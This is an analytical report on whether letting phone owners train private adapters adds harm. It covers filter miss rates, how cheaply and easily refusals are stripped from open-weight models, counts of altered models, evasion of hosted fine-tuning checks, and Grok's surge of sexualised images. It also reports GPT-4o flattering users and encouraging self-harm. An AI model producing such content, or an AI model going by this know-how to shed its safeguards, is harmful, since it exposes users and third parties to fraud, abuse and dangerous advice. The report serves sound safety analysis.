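*HyperSafe* reports that Llama Guard 4, a filter with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, 6.7% in another list, and 53.6% in a third, BeaverTails. The paper proposes a competing method that was trained on part of BeaverTails, so its comparison with Llama Guard 4 may be unfair. The gap between the lists still suggests that a filter can perform well on one set of requests and poorly on another.

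None of these results measure Apple's or Microsoft's filters. Each of Apple's two safety models is one-fortieth the size of Llama Guard 4. They might perform worse because they are smaller, or better if Apple designed them for the requests iPhone users make.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a phone's original model would answer 5 out of 100 harmful requests and an adapted one would answer 40. If the filter misses 6.7% of requests, and is equally likely to miss a request whether the model would answer or refuse it, about 0.3 harmful answers get past the filter with the original model and 2.7 with the adapted one. If the filter misses 53.6%, about 2.7 and 21 harmful answers get past it.

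In both cases, the adapter makes harmful answers eight times as common. A good filter keeps the total small but doesn't cancel the adapter's effect. The filter would help less if it tended to miss the requests that the adapted model answers. Testing worst-case adapters with the filter switched on would show whether this happens.

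## Whom does the effort of local fine-tuning keep out, and would a built-in tool let them in?

Anyone can download a model that someone else has altered so that it doesn't refuse requests, so the effort of fine-tuning at home mostly keeps out people like Ruth, who want a model trained on their own material. A built-in tool would let them in, along with some people who would misuse a model only if doing so took almost no work. Nobody has measured the size of either group.

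### The effort on each route

Removing a model's refusals at home takes little time or money. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey of altered open-weight models, cites a study that removed nearly all of Llama 2's refusals in about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Another team spent less than $200 to strip most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think fine-tuning away safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the developer has trained the model to resist it. They are less sure how much of an obstacle obtaining the training examples is.

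The larger barrier is skill, but this has fallen too. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, people needed a working knowledge of a model's internals to remove its refusals until late 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American radio network NPR, the head of another security company says a $400 laptop is enough. However, a tool like this only removes refusals. To teach a model to write like her, Ruth would still have to collect her emails and run the training herself.

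Derek can avoid even this much work by downloading an altered model. Sokhansanj found that altered models most commonly had about eight billion weights, a size many home computers can run, and that more than half came in a format designed for ordinary computers. Derek doesn't need any training examples, but he has to know that such models exist, find one and install a program to run it.

Some services run altered models for customers, who need only a web browser. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 52 web applications that used models without safeguards. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. 10a Labs found 110 projects that connected such models to Telegram, where someone with no technical knowledge can use them by sending a message.

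On Ruth's invented phone, the owner already has the hardware and only needs to know how to choose a folder. But the phone learns only from the examples it is given, so Derek would have to write or find perhaps ten to a hundred harmful requests with compliant answers. This could easily take longer than downloading an altered model.

| Route | Hardware | Money | Time | Skill | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
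| Fine-tuning an open-weight model at home | A computer with a good graphics card or plenty of memory | Little, for someone who owns the computer | Minutes to hours of training, plus setting up | Installing software and fixing errors | Needed |
| Downloading an altered model | An ordinary laptop, for a small model | None | An evening for a beginner | Finding a model and installing a program | Not needed |
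| Using a service that runs an altered model | Any phone or computer | About $20 a month in one case | Minutes | Finding the service | Not needed |
| The built-in tool (invented) | The phone | None | One night of charging | Choosing a folder | Needed |

The times and skills in the table are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have timed beginners on each route.

The built-in tool would become much easier to misuse if people could share what they made with it. People already share variants of image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict real individuals. Most were LoRA adapters. Making one took as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times, an average of more than 400 times each, so the people who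 used them far outnumbered those who trained them.

If phones accepted adapters trained on other phones, one skilled person could train an adapter that removes refusals, and people without that skill would only have to open the file. A phone maker could prevent this by making each adapter work only on the phone that trained it. People might then share sets of harmful examples instead, but each recipient would still have to run the training.

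### How many altered models people can download

Researchers have counted altered models in several ways, and their totals differ because they counted different things.

| Source | What it counts | Count | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Models whose names or descriptions suggest weakened safeguards, to September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | Models altered to remove refusals, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not given |
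| WYSU | Models altered by one popular method, May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | Not given |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | Over 19 million for one model |

Lin and colleagues used the broadest definition. The developer of their most downloaded model released it without any safeguards, so its 19 million downloads don't show how much people want altered models. Sokhansanj's search terms included words for role-play, so that count may include models that nobody altered to remove refusals. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and didn't have people check the sorting.

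Altered models account for a small share of open-weight model downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model use, tracks about 1,500 prominent models and reports more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The 43.1 million downloads of altered models equal about 1.4% of that total, although the two studies cover different periods. Sokhansanj makes a similar comparison with a single popular model of about seven billion weights, which had 38.4 million downloads.

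These download counts don't show how many people use altered models. Hugging Face counts another download when someone runs the same model on a new computer, and it doesn't publish figures for each user. One enthusiast might try thirty models, while someone who gets a copy from a friend isn't counted. Download counts were also missing for about a tenth of the models.

An altered model that someone downloads may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80%, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

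Even so, anyone who looks for an altered model has thousands to choose from, and the supply would be hard to cut off. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. One account that had published 936 repackaged copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models kept circulating.

### Three groups of users

Determined misusers are willing to spend days or pay for help. They include criminal gangs with their own programmers, but also some people without technical skills. WYSU describes a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI and asked how to get around a model's safeguards. Another user recommended a tool for removing refusals. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions.

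Casual misusers will do harm if it is easy but give up if it isn't. A pupil might ask his phone for cruel messages to send to a classmate, get a refusal and lose interest. Derek could belong to either group. If his phone refuses to write scam emails, he might spend Saturday looking for another model, which would make him determined, or forget about it, which would make him casual.

Accidental users don't want a model that refuses less. Ruth would be one of them if training on her newsletters weakened the refusals of the model on her phone. She may never ask it for anything harmful, but her son might. She might also ask about a medicine when she is feeling very low and get an answer that the original model would have withheld.

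The argument that people can already use open-weight models depends on the substitution share, s. For determined misusers, s is probably close to one, because they have a reason to look for an altered model, many are available, and people on forums will help. Withholding the phone tool would therefore prevent very little of the harm they do.

The argument is weaker for casual misusers, because getting an altered model takes only an evening's work but they won't put in that much effort. Their s should rise as altered models become easier to find and run. A phone tool might therefore add less harm in 2028 than the same tool would have added in 2024.

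The argument barely applies to accidental users like Ruth, who would never have looked for an altered model. The exceptions are the few hobbyists who would otherwise have fine-tuned a model at home, because that model's refusals might have weakened too. For them, a phone with an outer filter could even be safer.

People can also move between groups. If Ruth's son notices that her phone answers questions his own refuses, he may start borrowing it to ask them. He might then train an adapter on his own phone to get the same answers.

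### How many people a built-in tool could reach

A phone maker could offer its tool to very many people at once. According to McCullough, Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices in April 2026. Apple has more than two billion active devices, but only the newer ones can run its language model, and there seems to be no public count of those.

Most owners would probably ignore a tool for training adapters, but if 1% of the people with Gemini Nano used one, that would be 1.4 million people. By comparison, all the altered models that 10a Labs found came from a little over a thousand producers and a similar number of people who repackaged their work.

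There is no good figure for how many people run language models on their own computers, let alone fine-tune them. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 self-hosted language model services that anyone could reach over the internet. This count leaves out home computers that don't accept outside connections, probably most of them, and likely includes many company servers. For comparison, Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Probably only a small minority of AI users run their own models, and even fewer fine-tune them.

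Many times more people might therefore train adapters if the tool were built in. Most of the newcomers would be like Ruth, since more people want help with their writing than want to commit fraud. But an accidental user is much less likely to cause harm than someone who intends it, so accidental users wouldn't necessarily cause most of the harm.

### What people did when altering models became easier

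No study appears to have asked users of altered models what they would have done without them. Some indirect evidence comes from how the number of users changes when a tool becomes easier to use.

The release of the free tool in late 2025 allows one such comparison. People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. If the tool had only replaced older methods, the monthly total would have stayed roughly the same, so most of the models made with it seem to be ones that people would not otherwise have made.

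Part of the increase could have happened without the tool, for example because developers released new models for people to alter. But Sokhansanj saw growth slowing in the months before the tool came out, so new releases are less likely to explain such a large jump. A bigger limitation is that these producers are enthusiasts who publish their work. Making an altered model isn't the same as harming someone with it, and casual misusers may respond to convenience differently.

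10a Labs also counted software projects that use altered models. People published about 30 a month on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in altered models, around when a service for downloading and running models with one command became widely used. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention this service, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on how easy the models are to obtain than on how many exist.

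If this is right, it weakens the claim that a phone tool adds nothing because altered models are already plentiful. People had thousands of altered models before mid-2025 but built relatively little with them. However, the timing could be a coincidence, because AI coding assistants also improved a lot in 2025 and made every kind of software project easier. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, and it had no data on how many people used them.

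### The surge of images from Grok

A better-known case involves Grok, an AI chatbot with an account on the social network X, where users can publicly ask it to edit a photo. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* reports that X launched one-click image editing with Grok in late December 2025. Tools that could undress people in photos already existed, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* notes that X's problem with nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images extended well beyond Grok.

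On 31 December, Elon Musk, who owns X, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that. It posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

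There are two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of them and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised, which comes to about three million of the 4.6 million images in that period.

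The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center didn't examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether the people shown had consented, so some of the images may have been harmless, like Musk's picture of himself.

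The size of the surge suggests that s was low for most of the people who used Grok to make sexualised images, even though they could have found other tools with a quick search. If most of them would otherwise have used another tool, other tools should have produced roughly 1.8 million fewer sexualised images in those nine days. Nobody has published figures for other tools in that period, but a drop that large seems unlikely. Conger and colleagues compare the surge with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos on a forum and images from a chatbot aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

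It is unclear how much of the surge came from convenience, because Musk's post advertised the feature at almost the same time that it became easier to use. The fourteenfold rise is in images of every kind, because there is no published estimate of how many of the 311,762 earlier images were sexualised.

Some of the same images might have appeared elsewhere later. When X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell significantly, as one would expect if many users were casual. But the limit didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could make sexual images in private. Some users may have moved, and outsiders couldn't count the images they made there.

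Private adapters differ from Grok in ways that would probably make a surge smaller. Grok users only had to type a request, while Derek would have to collect examples and wait overnight. Grok also posted its images publicly, which showed other users what was possible and encouraged them to copy it, while an adapted phone would show its answers only to its user. The Grok case is good evidence that an existing alternative doesn't guarantee a high s, but it isn't a basis for estimating s for a phone.

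### A calculation with invented numbers

The formula for added harm, N × h × (c − s), can show how much each of the three groups might matter. All the inputs in the table are invented. One unit of harm is what the average determined misuser would do with an open-weight model that never refuses. The average casual misuser would do a tenth as much, and the average accidental user a thousandth as much.

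| Group | N | h | s | Added harm if c = 1 | Added harm if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined misusers | 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 50 | −450 |
| Casual misusers | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Accidental users | 500,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 601,000 | | | 9,550 | 3,800 |

If c is one, the adapted phone is as dangerous as the open-weight model. Determined misusers then add 1,000 × 1 × (1 − 0.95) = 50 units. They are the most dangerous people in the example, but the tool adds very little because 95% of them would have used an open-weight model anyway. The 100,000 casual misusers add 9,000 units, or about 94% of the total. Accidental users outnumber casual misusers five to one but add much less because each is so unlikely to cause harm.

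If the phone's filter or its weaker model cuts c to 0.5, determined misusers do 450 units less harm than they would without the tool. If they all downloaded an open-weight model instead of using the phone's, their entry would be zero and the total would be 4,250.

With these inputs, whether the tool adds or reduces harm depends on s for casual misusers. If c is 0.5 and half of them would have used an open-weight model, their contribution drops from 4,000 to zero and the total falls to −200, a slight reduction in harm. The total changes sign when s for this group is 0.48. Someone who thinks most casual misusers would find an altered model can therefore conclude that the phone tool is harmless or even helpful, while someone who thinks most would give up will conclude that it adds harm. No published evidence could settle the disagreement.

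When c is one, the casual misusers' s changes the size of the total, but the total stays positive. So the outer filter matters, because a phone maker can try to lower c but can't do much about how many people would have downloaded an altered model.

The number of casual misusers matters almost as much. Most of them would have to collect harmful examples before the tool was useful, which might deter nearly all of them. If only 1,000 remained, they would add 90 units of harm when c is one. Accidental users would then be the largest source of added harm, at 500 units.

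The figure for accidental users is uncertain too. The table's 500,000 could arise if the owners of 1% of Gemini Nano's 140 million devices made adapters and about a third of those adapters removed the model's refusals. If ten times as many people used the tool, the group would add 5,000 units instead of 500. But if each adapted model answered 2 more harmful requests in every 100, as Ruth's did in the earlier example, and harm rose in proportion, c for this group would be about 0.02 and the 500,000 users would add 10 units.

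An average can also hide rare but severe harm. An h of 0.001 could mean that every accidental user causes trivial harm, or that one in ten thousand suffers harm ten times as bad as an average determined misuser causes. The total harm is the same in both cases, but a phone maker would need to respond to them very differently.

Researchers could measure some of these inputs. They could estimate c for particular harms with worst-case adapter tests. A phone maker could count how many people train adapters without looking at what they train, and laboratory tests on typical personal writing could show how many of those adapters weaken refusals. Neither would show how many people meant to misuse the model. Estimating h would also be hard, since Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams and similar crimes are well documented but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe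 they are.

Nobody has measured s for any group. Asking people wouldn't work well, because those who misuse models have reasons to lie and may not know what they would have done. Researchers could learn more by checking whether people move to alternatives when a company suddenly restricts a tool. X imposed such a restriction in January 2026, but no one seems to have counted the images other tools made before and after it.

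## What difference would inspection make?

Inspection could block some adapters that remove the model's refusals, and it could show the developer how common they are. Users like Ruth would normally lose their privacy, although a phone could run some of the same tests without sending anything back. The best evidence on how such checks work comes from companies that fine-tune closed models on their own servers. That kind of fine-tuning is also one of the baselines for judging private adapters.

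### What hosted services check

If Ruth uploads her newsletters and emails to one of these hosted services, the company can examine them before training, test the finished model, and watch how she uses it.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide to its cloud service for OpenAI's models, describes an automatic scan of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds anything above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Ruth's newsletters would almost certainly pass. Derek's scam emails might pass too, because fraud isn't one of the categories.

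After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model to see how often it gives harmful replies. Customers can't deploy a model that does so too often, and they can't change the threshold. The guide covers older models such as GPT-4o, so some details may have changed.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that the company tests each finished model on its own service in 13 categories and blocks the model if too many replies in any category fail. One category covers instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders, so the test might catch the answer that Ruth's son could get. OpenAI also tells the customer which categories failed, so Ruth could learn that her newsletters had weakened the model. At home, she would have to think of testing it herself.

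These tests can also block harmless work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model trained to plan data analysis failed the safety test. The customer adds that an earlier dataset that had passed now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

Once a model is in use, Microsoft filters prompts and replies as they pass through its servers. It also looks for patterns that suggest repeated misuse and may select a sample of a customer's conversations for review. AI models do most of this reviewing, but authorised employees can read flagged conversations. Some customers can get permission to opt out of human review, though Microsoft may still check their conversations automatically and restrict their access.

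AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes similar classifiers on Amazon's cloud service. These classifiers may also run on fine-tuned models. If they flag a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend customers who don't reply or won't comply. This kind of monitoring is probably the most likely to catch Derek, because hundreds of similar messages about unpaid bills might look suspicious even if each email seems harmless on its own.

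Casper and colleagues cite several experiments that weakened models through hosted fine-tuning services, so people can evade these checks. The checks probably work best on people who weaken a model by accident and have no reason to hide anything, so they are more useful in Ruth's case than against a determined criminal. The companies don't seem to publish how many weakened models their checks catch or miss, so outsiders can't tell how much safety is lost when training moves to a phone.

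Hosted fine-tuning is also becoming harder to get from OpenAI, which closed its service to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new training jobs in January 2027 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). But Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still explains how to train its models, and Microsoft (2026) was adding features to its service in April.

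### What an adapter's weights can reveal

A developer that received Ruth's adapter could load it into the model and test the replies, as OpenAI does. It might also learn something without running the model, by using software to look for patterns in the adapter's weights.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 rank-8 adapters he made for a Llama model with three billion weights. The table leaves out four that came from an earlier experiment.

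| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Trained to imitate the answers that human raters preferred | 11.2% |
| Harmful | 8 | Trained on pairs of answers to prefer the more harmful one | 26.6% |
| Unhelpful | 6 | Trained on pairs of answers to prefer the less helpful one | 15.3% |
| Constructed | 10 | Calculated from the model's internal activity, without training | No coherent text |

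For each matrix that an adapter changes, Paul multiplied B by A to get the full correction. He measured how large the correction was, how evenly it was spread across directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on these measurements from 23 adapters correctly sorted another 11 into healthy and altered.

Paul also compared the classifier's scores with the models' behavior on the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' study. Across the 24 healthy, harmful and unhelpful adapters, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Most of the correlation came from the gap between healthy and altered adapters. Nearly all the scores were close to zero or one, so they did little to distinguish slightly weakened models from badly weakened ones. Among the harmful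 adapters alone, larger corrections correlated almost perfectly with more harmful replies, but Paul hadn't planned this test in advance.

The classifier failed completely on constructed adapters, a kind absent from its training data. Paul had trained it on healthy adapters and adapters made from pairs of answers, and it rated every constructed adapter as healthier than every adapter made from pairs. A phone maker relying on the classifier could approve the adapters it most needed to stop. However, the constructed adapters produced only gibberish, so the failure may reflect a faulty way of making them.

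The classifier may partly have learned to recognise the training method, because all the healthy adapters learned by imitating answers and none of the harmful ones did. Ruth and Derek would both train by imitation, she on newsletters and he on harmful requests with compliant answers. Paul tested no harmful adapter trained this way.

His comparison of the harmful and unhelpful groups avoids this problem, because he trained both in the same way with the same settings. The classifier separated them perfectly, which suggests that the weights reflect what an adapter learned, but the test included only five adapters. The classifier also scored the unhelpful adapters as altered, although they gave only about four more harmful replies per hundred requests than the healthy ones. It might similarly raise a false alarm about an adapter that had only learned Ruth's style.

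Paul studied one model, adapted only two kinds of matrix and made every altered adapter on purpose. He expects accidental changes to be harder to detect. His results justify more research, but a phone maker couldn't yet use the method to approve or reject adapters.

If such a method became reliable, the developer wouldn't need to receive the adapter. The phone could analyse the weights overnight, test the adapted model with a standard set of harmful requests, and warn Ruth if it had stopped refusing them. Hosted services already keep very little from these tests. Microsoft, for example, logs only whether a fine-tuned model is deployable. Even that result could stay on the phone, although no phone maker seems to offer such a test. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs that could show an adapter came from an approved training process without revealing the data.

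### What a developer can still control

A phone maker that sees neither the adapter nor the training data still has some control over how people use them.

| Control | Hosted fine-tuning | Private adapter on a phone | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Yes | Only if the phone does it | No |
| Testing the finished model | Yes | Only if the phone does it | Only if the user does it |
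| Outer filter | Yes | Yes | Only if the user keeps one |
| Watching for patterns of misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Withdrawing the adapted model | Yes | Through an update | No |

The outer filter is probably the most important of these. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that such filters act as a barrier but don't directly influence the model's behaviour. A filter on Ruth's phone would therefore leave her adapter as weak as before, and anything the filter missed would reach her son. But the phone maker could improve the filter in an update without knowing which phones had weakened models.

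A model's developer can also control who distributes adapters. Apple required an entitlement to distribute them, so it could know which developer accounts had permission and could refuse or withdraw it. But this wouldn't have stopped Derek from making an adapter for his own use.

Apple also reviews apps before they enter its App Store. A reviewer might notice an adapted model giving dangerous answers, but could try only a few prompts. An app maker that kept adapters on its own server might replace one after the review. Neither control would apply on Ruth's hypothetical phone, because she isn't distributing an adapter or an app.

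### Retiring adapters through updates

Updates give a phone maker more power over adapters than permissions do. Training an adapter finds a correction BA for one set of weights W. If an update replaces W with a new model's weights, the old correction no longer fits, and it might do nothing useful or not load at all.

This is why each of Apple's adapters worked with only one version of the model. During the trial period, Apple changed the model and had to release a new toolkit. There is no toolkit for version 27 of the operating systems. When someone installs that version, an app's old adapter stops working, whether it was harmless or dangerous, and Apple doesn't have to know what it did or who had it.

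Hosted services can retire models more directly. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it retires their base model, and it has set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it can act sooner for safety reasons.

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't remove the copies people already had.

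A phone maker's power to withdraw adapters is also limited, because people who don't install the update can keep using their old ones. Many of them should eventually update to get security fixes, but a phone too old for the new software may keep its old adapters indefinitely.

An update also doesn't delete the examples that people trained on. If the new phone software still includes the training tool, Derek can use it on the same folder to train another adapter overnight. The update stops him only if the company also removes the tool, changes how it trains, or improves the filter. Ruth also has to retrain her adapter, even though nothing was wrong with it.

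Apple's toolkit also gave app makers copies of the base model on their own computers, and Apple couldn't withdraw those copies by updating phones. An app maker could presumably keep running the old model and adapter there with the toolkit's Python code. A tool that kept both the model and the training on the phone would be easier to withdraw.

### What nobody can count

A phone maker also needs a reason to withdraw a tool, and private adapters make it hard to find one. A hosted service can measure what share of its customers' models fail a safety test. If nothing leaves the phone, the phone maker doesn't know whether one in a thousand adapters or one in three has lost its refusals. It might learn of a problem only from a news story or a lawsuit.

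Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are hard to track too, but researchers can at least download the altered models that people publish, which is why 10a Labs and others could count them. Ruth's adapter would never appear on a public site, and neither would a model she fine-tuned at home and kept to herself. Private adapters could therefore create many weakened models that no researcher could find.

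App makers can see a little more. Microsoft advises those who use Phi Silica to monitor changes in how often the content filter triggers. If an app's filter began blocking many more replies after the app maker loaded a new adapter, that would suggest the adapter had weakened the model. This monitoring wouldn't reveal harmful answers that the filter missed.

A phone maker could also estimate how many adapters remove the model's refusals without finding out whether any one person's adapter does. Each phone would test its owner's adapter and then flip a virtual coin. On heads, it would report truthfully whether the adapter removes refusals. On tails, it would flip again and report yes or no at random. If the true share of such adapters is p, the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5p. If 30% of 100,000 phones report yes, the phone maker can estimate that p is about 10%. A yes from one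 phone would not prove that its adapter removes refusals, because the answer may have come from the coin.

Statisticians have long used this method to ask embarrassing questions. It would give only a rough answer here, because people like Derek might turn the reports off. It would also count lost refusals rather than the harm they caused. Still, it could show how often ordinary personal writing weakens a model, which researchers don't know.

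### What users gain from privacy

Ruth's emails contain other people's secrets as well as her own. Some readers may have written to her about an illness or a divorce, and they never agreed to let her send their letters to an AI company. Microsoft promises that other customers can't see uploaded training data, and that it won't train its general models on the data without permission. But Ruth would still have to trust the company, and an employee might read one of her conversations if the system flagged it. AWS keeps all conversations with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. A doctor or lawyer might not be allowed to send a client's documents to such a service.

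Fine-tuning an open-weight model at home offers the same privacy as a private adapter, so the adapter adds privacy only for people who wouldn't have done so. It also adds the most risk among these people, who have a low substitution share. If we count the risk from Ruth's adapter as added because she would never have trained a model at home, we should count her privacy as added too.

The benefits and risks don't always fall on the same person. Ruth gets help with her newsletter, while her son may see a dangerous answer. Derek might value his privacy too, but the pensioners he writes to gain nothing from it. Nobody seems to have measured how much people would value a private adapter, so there is no figure to compare with the harm.

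If phone makers refuse to allow private adapters, some people may turn to an open-weight model with no filter. Whether the refusal is counterproductive depends on how many do so. Suppose, as an invented example, that the phone's original model answers 5 in every 100 harmful requests, an adapted model answers 7, and the phone's filter misses half of the harmful answers. People using private adapters would then get 3.5 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. If adapters were refused, people who kept the original model would get 2.5, and people who fine-tuned a similar model at home would get 7 because they would have no filter.

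In this example, withholding the tool increases the number of harmful answers only if more than 22% of its would-be users fine-tune a model at home instead. It seems very unlikely that so many people like Ruth would do that. But if the filter missed only a tenth of harmful answers, the threshold would fall to about 3%, which is easier to believe. A phone maker with a good filter therefore has a stronger case for offering private adapters than one with a poor filter.

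The threshold is easier to reach with app makers, because they already know how to train a model and have a product that depends on one. Ending Apple's adapters is therefore more likely to have moved people to unfiltered models than denying phone owners a tool like Ruth's would be.

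## Is a developer responsible for its training tool if others offer the same?

A phone maker that lets people train private adapters can be responsible for the results even if its customers could have done the same elsewhere. The alternatives are good evidence about whether the tool increases total harm. They matter less to whether the company deserves blame, and they may hardly matter to a court.

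### Harm, blame and liability

Suppose Derek trains an adapter on his phone and uses it to cheat a pensioner. If he would otherwise have used an open-weight model, the phone maker's training tool hasn't added to the total harm. But if the phone maker never checked whether people like Derek had alternatives, it was lucky, and most people would still think it had behaved badly.

A tool can also add harm when its developer seems to have done nothing wrong. A phone maker might test adapters on thousands of samples of ordinary writing, find that the model still refuses harmful requests, add a good filter and only then release the tool. If Ruth's newsletters still weaken her model's refusals and her son is injured because of an answer it gives him, the tool has added harm, because Ruth would never have fine-tuned a model at home. A court might order the company to pay, since product liability in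 the EU doesn't depend on fault.

The formula for added harm can't determine who is to blame, because blame also depends on what the developer knew and what it could easily have done to prevent the harm. Legal liability depends on statutes and past cases.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that the same defence would cover a hired killer or a torturer, because someone is always willing to do those jobs.

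The defence that others would do the same anyway is difficult to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, though few people would accept it from a torturer. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference. A phone maker can likewise argue that people who can't train private adapters on its phones will fine-tune an open-weight model or buy a competitor's phone.

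Glover doesn't think it helps to give the common reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. He draws on another philosopher, David Lyons, who argued that a fair version of the question has to include the full circumstances. For the scientist, the question becomes what would happen if every qualified person took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change. For the phone maker, the question has to include the fact that people can already fine-tune models at home, so the answer depends on how many would do so, which is the substitution share again.

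Glover finds side effects more promising. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead. He may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A phone maker that refuses to offer adapters could move its engineers to safer kinds of personalisation, and its refusal would probably get more attention than one scientist's. But Glover warns that side effects aren't always a reason to refuse. If the company's tool had a good filter and its customers would otherwise choose a tool without one, the side effects would be a reason to offer it.

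Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it. A large phone maker that introduces private adapters might similarly lead competitors to copy it and customers to expect a model they can retrain. In this way, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Glover adds that people often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. A company that measures its marginal risk against today's market could therefore miss the effect of its own release on that market.

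### Many small contributions

Glover also considers acts that make a difference too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, and one points out that nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, but no bandit has done noticeable harm to anyone.

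Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Suppose 20 companies offer private adapters and each tool leads to 50 extra scams a year. Nobody could detect 50 extra scams in national crime figures, but each company would still be responsible for its 50.

The principle applies less clearly if customers would switch from one company's tool to another's, because no company could then prevent any scams by withdrawing alone. Glover compares this to an election that a candidate wins by a large majority, where one vote more or less doesn't change the result. The real situation is probably in between, since some of a new tool's users would come from competitors and others would not otherwise have trained an adapter.

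Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a summary of a class on Glover's paper, records another objection, that each person in Los Angeles adds so little to the polluted air that it isn't obvious that anyone does wrong. Another student thought Glover was only trying to show that we cause harm more often than we think. The pollution objection has less force for a phone maker, because a single decision about its tool can affect millions of customers.

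### Refusing on principle

Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. A phone maker could similarly reason that it should not supply models without refusals, even if people may get them elsewhere.

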